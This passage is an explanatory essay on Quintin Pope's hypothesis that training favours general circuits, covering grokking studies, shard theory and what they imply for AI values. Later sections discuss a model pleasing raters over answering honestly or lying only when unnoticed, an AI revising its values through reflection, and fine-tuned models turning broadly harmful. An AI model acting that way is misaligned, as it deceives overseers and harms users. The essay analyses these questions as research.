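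*Semi-grokking* should occur near the critical size, where neither circuit has a clear advantage and the network may settle on a mixture. Semi-grokking was harder to produce. Of 200 runs with between 1,500 and 2,050 examples, at least six ended with clearly improved but imperfect validation accuracy, 83% in one case. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalising fully, and some had several plateaus. Varma and colleagues speculate that at each rise the network switches to a more efficient generalising circuit that took longer to learn. The network would then reach the rule gradually, but still by replacing one circuit with another, and their explanation assumes that no circuits lie between the memorising and the generalising kinds.

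Like Pope's hypothesis, the theory starts from the idea that one circuit can serve many examples. In Chatterjee and Zielinski's four-example model, the two ideas favor the same solution. The shared weight gets the biggest push, and relying mostly on it also keeps the sum of the squared weights small. That sum is 4 with four private weights of 1, but only 0.8 with a shared weight of 0.8 and private weights of 0.2, which is the lowest value at which all four answers are right.

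The two ideas make different predictions about ungrokking. Suppose that 500 examples remain. By Pope's count, the generalising circuit is reinforced 500 times as often as a memorised answer. It is also already in place, and no new examples weaken it. Coverage therefore doesn't explain why the network loses this circuit. The parameter norm each circuit needs explains both the loss and why there is a threshold. At least where weight decay is at work, a small parameter norm seems to matter more than frequent reinforcement.

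### Grokking without weight decay

Varma and colleagues say the biggest limitation of their explanation is that it relies on weight decay, because networks sometimes grok without it. They suspect that some other force has a similar effect. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), a tiny network learning addition modulo 10 grokked in 20% of runs without weight decay, in 90% with a moderate amount, and in none with ten times that amount.

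In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for the low rate. They found that once a network has fitted its training data, most of the gradient just scales up all of its outputs, which makes the network more confident without changing any answer. Eventually the rounding problem behind the slingshots sets in, the gradients for the right answers vanish, and learning stops, sometimes before generalisation has begun.

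Prieto and colleagues replaced the usual formula for turning scores into probabilities with one that grows more slowly and avoids the rounding. Networks trained on 40% of the sums modulo 113 then grokked without weight decay, even though their weights grew substantially. Each step used all the training examples, so there was no noise from small batches either. When Prieto and colleagues instead removed the part of the gradient that only scales up the outputs, the networks generalised quickly, with no long period of overfitting.

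These results fit Pope's hypothesis better than the work on efficiency does, since gradient descent alone moved the networks from memorising to generalising. But they don't show that coverage was the reason.

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, offer a reason for the delay that connects with the gradient arithmetic. They also observed grokking without weight decay and with growing weights. Their theory uses a table of the dot products between the gradients of the network's outputs for every pair of examples. Each dot product measures how much a step that changes one answer changes the other. In what they call lazy training, this table hardly changes, and the network fits the data using the similarities set by its starting weights. If those suit the task badly, it fits the training examples without generalising. Later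 it learns new features, the similarities change, and validation loss falls. Kumar and colleagues could lengthen or remove the delay by adjusting a single number that multiplies the network's output. On this account, the preference for shared changes can't produce generalisation until the network learns those features.

The effect of that preference then depends on how much error is left. Musat (2025), in *The Geometry of Grokking*, studied networks with weak weight decay and a squared-error loss, which memorisation can bring almost to zero. He proved that, in the limit of very small steps and very weak decay, weight decay alone drives further learning. The training examples only keep the network from drifting from correct answers.

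Musat's smallest illustration is a model that computes *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ and trains on the single example 1 + 1 = 2. Starting from −1 and 1, the weights quickly reach 0 and 2, which give the right answer for this sum but not for others. Weight decay then slowly moves the weights along the line where they still sum to 2, until both are close to 1 and the model can add any two numbers. More frequent reinforcement could not have caused this change, because the model already fit the example.

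In *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, Gning and Dohmatob (2026) analyse a model in which both situations can arise. Every example contains one weak feature that always indicates the right answer and many random, irrelevant ones. The model learns to use the irrelevant features quickly and the useful one slowly. If there are fewer irrelevant features than examples, say 360 for 400 examples, the model may use them to get nearly every training answer right, but they can't fit the labels exactly. Only the useful feature can remove the remaining error, so the model relies on it more and more and groks without weight decay. If the irrelevant features outnumber the examples, they can remove the error completely. The model then stops increasing its reliance on the useful feature and does no better than chance on new data.

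The useful feature covers every training example in both cases, so coverage alone doesn't show whether the hypothesis explains grokking. Pope's mechanism can still explain grokking where memorisation is imperfect, but the explanation weakens as memorisation approaches perfection.

### Pope's change of mind

In July 2023, in a review of recent papers on grokking, Pope wrote that the original excitement had been much overdone. He thought grokking was probably a minor artifact of optimisation, no more closely connected to the core of how networks generalise than a network's ordinary success on a standard set of test images. By then other researchers had shown that different training settings could remove the delay in generalisation. Pope concluded that grokking is a symptom of a moderately bad set-up, which makes the network memorise first but includes some weak regularisation (pressure against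 memorising solutions, such as weight decay or noise) that later corrects the mistake.

Later work supports the part about the set-up. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained transformers of many sizes on modular division and separately measured how long each took to memorise an equal amount of random data. Small networks generalised without any delay, even when they were large enough to memorise the whole training set. Larger networks memorise faster, and a consistent delay appeared at roughly the size where memorising became quicker than generalising. This delay shows which solution the network reaches first, but is only weak evidence of which one gradient descent eventually prefers.

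Pope had also run new experiments on modular arithmetic, with no weight decay, a low learning rate, all the training examples in every step, and 64-bit precision for the loss. These choices remove or reduce every source of regularisation that Pope knew of, including the slingshots. The network memorised its training data but did not grok, as validation loss did not fall within 30,000 steps. One reader objected that an unregularised network might need a million steps or more. Pope answered that the network did generalise within 30,000 steps when some regularisation was restored, using either batches of 50 examples or a higher learning rate.

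The review lowered Pope's estimate of grokking's importance but did not withdraw the claim that gradient descent prefers general circuits. The new runs are close to what the 2022 post would predict, given its claim that noise and weight decay would help. But they suggest that without such help, any preference for general circuits was too weak to be visible within 30,000 steps.

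## What it implies for capabilities and values

Pope ends the 2022 post by speculating about learning in general, in brains as well as networks, and about whether AI systems will learn the concepts and values that people want them to. His later doubts about grokking don't affect this part of the post.

### A habit of generalising

Pope guesses that many effective learning systems favour circuits that make lots of predictions. The brain seems to do this, since memories and skills fade unless refreshed, and brain regions that served a lost sense start processing input from the other senses.

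Pope also suggests that a capable system might learn to generalise as a habit of thought, in addition to whatever the training process favours, because generalising helps with so many problems. Pope calls this "mesa-generalization", after mesa-optimization, the possibility that a trained system runs an optimisation process of its own. The human examples are religions, ideologies and conspiracy theories, which explain a large part of the world with a single framework. They make many predictions that are hard to check, and Pope suspects that this is part of their appeal.

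These examples differ from the hypothesis because training penalises wrong answers, whereas nothing comparable constrains a conspiracy theory. A learned habit of generalising could therefore favour breadth for its own sake. Pope thinks the habit might help, since philosophers have long tried to reach a universal ethics by generalising, and people might steer an AI system towards doing the same. It might also be dangerous, because we could learn little from the training data about which kind of habit the system had picked up.

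Pope also warns that early success in aligning AI systems might not last once they become more capable than people. If training favours the concepts that apply most often, a system of roughly human ability should form concepts much like ours, so aligning it may look easy. A more capable system could form concepts that apply more widely than any of ours. The same preference that first selected the human concept of harm, for example, would then replace it with a broader one.

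Whether the old concept would disappear depends on what the system still has to predict. A language model needs the human concept of harm to predict what people write about harm, even if it also has broader concepts, so training on human text would keep reinforcing it. But the concept could survive as knowledge about people without affecting how the system acts.

Pope sounded more optimistic in a later interview with AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, where he argued that alignment generalises much further than capabilities. In his example, everybody already knows that molecular machines shouldn't take people apart, even though nobody knows which twenty proteins would start off their construction. The host, Daniel Filan, objected that training can often reward skills such as doing science, because they are useful for many tasks, but can reward good values only where somebody can tell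 good behaviour from bad. On that view, capabilities would have wider coverage than values, in the terms of the 2022 post.

Pope replied that a system needs data from a new field to become competent in it, and that the same data would help people judge the system's plans. The protein example shows that people can judge outcomes they could not have produced, but not that a system trained on their judgements will act on those judgements.

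### Right answers for the wrong reason

A circuit with high coverage isn't necessarily the one the model's designers wanted, and this is the main limit on any hopeful reading of the hypothesis. In an example Pope gave on AXRP, researchers fine-tuned language models (trained them further on a small, specialised dataset) to judge whether one sentence follows logically from another. The models already represented this relation internally, but with some training data they learned to go by how many words the two sentences shared. This method gave perfect accuracy in training but failed on unfamiliar kinds of sentences.

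Suppose counting shared words gives the right answer on 950 of 1,000 training examples, and the logical relation gives it on all 1,000. The logical relation then covers only about 5% more examples, and the word count may well be easier to learn. Once the model relies on the word count, those 950 examples have little error left, so most of the remaining gradient comes from the 50 exceptions. Training on them may strengthen the model's use of the logical relation, but the model could also memorise them. If counting shared words works on all 1,000 examples, neither method has an advantage in coverage.

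Researchers trained an agent to find cheese in a maze, but during training they always put the cheese in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. Alex Turner's group later found that it had learned two tendencies, heading for cheese when cheese was nearby and for the upper right otherwise. Pope found this reassuring in one respect, because the agent kept doing what it had done in training. He said on the AXRP podcast that if behaviour carries over this consistently, people can find out by trial and error which training produces good behaviour.

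Human ratings are a harder case because raters can be wrong. If raters misjudge 5 answers in 100, a circuit for pleasing them fits all 100 ratings and a circuit for honest answers fits only 95, so coverage favours the wrong circuit. Pope's defence of honesty in the AXRP interview relies on a different bias, towards functions whose output changes little as the input changes. He argued that always being honest is such a function, whereas lying only when the rater won't notice depends on small details of the situation. Filan pointed out that "do whatever gets a high rating" can look just as simple. Pope agreed that training pushes towards highly rated behaviour, but doubted that this would generalise to anything as badly rated as killing people.

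### Shared and shallow circuits in language models

Muckatira and colleagues looked for a shift from narrow to broad learning of grammar in the first 2,000 training steps of small language models (35 to 130 million parameters). Each test item was a pair of sentences, such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" and the ungrammatical "Raymond is selling this sketches". In some pairs, the key phrase (here "this sketch" or "this sketches") had appeared word for word in the training text, and in others it had not. The 60-million-parameter model reached 80% accuracy on pairs with previously seen phrases 100 to 900 steps earlier than on the other pairs.

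A grammatical rule applies to far more sentences than any one phrase does, so coverage would predict this order. But phrases that occur in the training text probably also contain more common words, which the model may have known better. Muckatira and colleagues compared their results with random splits of the same sizes, but that doesn't rule out this explanation. They also selected only five of the benchmark's 67 datasets. Their filters removed those that the model learned too early or never learned, which left six, and they dropped one more because it showed no lag.

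Shared circuits and generalisation are more closely linked in arithmetic. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 language models 2,000 addition and subtraction problems in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. The median model solved 87.4% of them in digits, 36.4% in English, 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in Italian.

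For each format, they estimated how much every neuron contributed to the model's answer by comparing each problem with a version that swapped plus and minus. They counted the top 1% of neurons as the circuit. Judging from their overlap scores, the English circuit shared about a quarter of its neurons with the digit circuit, the Spanish one about a seventh and the Italian one about an eighth. Models with more overlap did better in English (correlation 0.75) and Spanish (0.58), but the trend in Italian was not statistically significant. When a problem in words barely engaged the digit circuit, the model nearly always got it wrong. Engaging the circuit made a correct answer more likely but did not guarantee it.

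So sharing a circuit is associated with generalising. The same figures are evidence against the idea that merging continues until one circuit does everything, since a single arithmetic circuit for all four formats would have the highest coverage and none of these models had one. Some difference is unavoidable, because a model has to read the number words of each language. De Varda and colleagues say they have no theory of why overlap predicts success. They also studied finished models, which can't show how the circuits formed.

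How much sharing researchers find depends heavily on the size of the parts they count. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied six tasks in five models. When they counted whole attention heads and blocks of neurons, a median of 89% of the parts that mattered for one example also mattered for at least half of the examples of that task. For single neurons, the figure was 4%. But the large parts were hardly specific to a task: disabling a task's own set lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling another task's set, compared with 29.4 points for single neurons. A block that every task needs will matter for nearly every example, but this may only be because all the model's processing passes through it.

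Li and Subramani also followed one model, OLMo-2-1B, through its initial training on general text. Reuse of the same parts across examples peaked within the first 32 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and then declined, whereas we would expect a rise on Pope's account. This is only weak evidence against merging, because the model did little better than chance on the tasks for most of that training.

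*The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape* suggests why merging might stop early. A network can learn two simple circuits one after the other if each reduces the loss by itself. If each circuit needs ten on/off switches in the right positions, searching for the two separately takes at most about 2,000 tries, while searching for a single circuit with twenty switches takes up to about a million. Gradient descent doesn't search blindly like this, so the numbers only illustrate the difference.

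The post tests this on images that combine a handwritten digit with a pattern. The digit and the pattern indicate the same label, so either is enough to classify the image. The network learned to use both, at similar rates. Suppose each method alone determines the label on 90% of images and guesses among ten labels on the rest. If their hard cases are unrelated, together they guess on only 1% of images, and the loss is a tenth of what either gives alone. Images that one method can't classify keep reinforcing the other, so both survive without merging.

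Pope's later picture of networks is close to this one. He told AXRP that they seem to work as ensembles of very many fairly shallow pathways. As evidence, he mentioned that swapping two neighbouring layers in the middle of a language model usually does little damage.

### Shard theory

Seven months after the post on general circuits, Pope and Turner published shard theory, a theory of how people come to have values. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, describes values as influences on decisions, called shards. In this theory, reinforcement creates shards and particular situations activate them.

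*Shard theory is it true for humans* retells the main example, a baby who enjoys juice. Drinking it triggers a reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts and movements that led to it, such as grabbing the pouch. In time the baby also learns to move around to find a pouch and to work out where one might be, and reward strengthens these steps too. The result is a juice shard, which favours plans that lead to juice but does not aim at reward itself. Pope told AXRP that reward is the chisel that shapes values and is distinct from them.

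Shard theory resembles the 2022 hypothesis in that whatever contributes to success more often grows stronger. This is only a resemblance, since Pope explained shard theory at length on the AXRP podcast without mentioning grokking or the earlier post. Under the 2022 hypothesis, narrow circuits merge into broad ones, but shards stay tied to the kinds of situation that formed them. For example, someone on a diet may hide the biscuits because a different shard takes over when biscuits are in view. Pope said he used to think that shards would make every bargain that benefited them all, so that a person would act as if pursuing one consistent goal. He now thinks this would take far too much computation, because the shards would have to predict every situation in which each of them might become active.

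Some values spread beyond the situations that formed them. Filan, who is vegan, said that an abstract principle determines what he orders from a menu. Pope suggested that people learn to prefer symmetry in their beliefs, and that this leads some of them to extend moral concern to animals. His explanation sounds much like mesa-generalization.

Simple reinforcement also doesn't fully explain how values form. In one experiment that Pope described on the AXRP podcast, rats learned to avoid a device that sprayed very salty water into their mouths. When researchers injected them with a compound that mimics severe salt deprivation, they went straight to the sprayer, although salt had never rewarded them. Pope proposes that the genome can attach value to something the rat has already learned to predict. *shard theory is it true for humans* objects that the theory omits top-down influences in the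 brain, which may make value learning less local than the juice example implies.

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, raised a more basic objection in response to a proposal by Turner for training an AI to value diamonds. Soares expects such training to produce many other shards, such as ones for glittering things, being near diamonds, or understanding the world. Once the system can reflect on itself, what it ends up valuing will depend on how it settles the conflicts between its shards. Similarly, a person who realizes they could drop a nuclear bomb but could never kill a hundred thousand people one after another might decide to care more about distant strangers, or less about people nearby.

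We also cannot assume that the stronger shard wins. A person may greatly enjoy mocking political opponents, feel only faintly uneasy about it, and on reflection side with the unease. If Soares is right, knowing how often training reinforced each shard would not tell us which values would last.

Pope doesn't reply directly to the objection in his AXRP interview, but two of his arguments bear on it. One is that an AI system doesn't need to copy human values exactly, as long as it wants to keep being good. He thinks this wish is simple enough for networks to learn easily, and notes that people find it easier to want to be good than to be good. But the argument assumes that the system's idea of "good" is roughly right, and reflection might change that idea.

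In his other argument, Pope conceded more to Soares. He agreed that a person can overhaul their whole morality by introspection, with no outward sign, but called this a bad property for an AI system to have. He preferred models like GPT-4, whose parameters change only when people train them on visible inputs and outputs. This would prevent hidden changes to the parameters, but a model can still reach a new conclusion by reasoning within a single conversation.

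### Broad misbehaviour from narrow training

Research on fine-tuning offers a more concrete case of behaviour spreading. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a safety-trained language model to write insecure code and found that it also gave harmful answers to unrelated remarks such as "I am bored". This effect is called emergent misalignment.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on several narrow datasets, including one of risky financial advice. In most cases, the better a model fitted the narrow data, the more it misbehaved elsewhere. They tried several learning-rate schedules on the financial data, but none clearly improved behaviour without raising the training loss. They also cite Soligo and colleagues' finding that models reach the broad solution much more easily than the narrow one.

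This looks like a preference for general circuits, but coverage can't explain it. If every training example is bad financial advice, a circuit for bad advice of any kind fits them no better than a circuit for bad financial advice, so something else must favour the broad one. It might be circuit efficiency, which decided a similar tie in the simulation by Varma and colleagues. Or the model may already have a broad circuit for imitating harmful people, built during its initial training on human text, perhaps with the help of frequent reinforcement, so that fine-tuning only needs to strengthen it.

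Part of the effect may come from models forgetting some of their earlier safety training, rather than from generalisation. Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions from an online forum, using either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answers. The downvoted answers made the models more broadly misaligned, but the upvoted ones also did so to some extent, even though they presumably taught nothing harmful.

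The models also gave much more harmful answers to some questions than to others. Their internal activity on each question before fine-tuning predicted between 20% and 50% of this variation, so the outcome depended partly on what they had learned earlier. Fine-tuning shifted their internal activity on unrelated questions in much the same direction as on the training questions, as we would expect if it changed something the models use to answer both.

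None of this isolates the effect of how often training reinforced the broad behaviour. A fairer test of coverage would train a model on bad financial advice mixed with good advice on other subjects, such as medicine and law. The circuit for bad advice of any kind would then be wrong on every added example, so if coverage matters, training should favour the narrow circuit, which gives bad advice only about finance.
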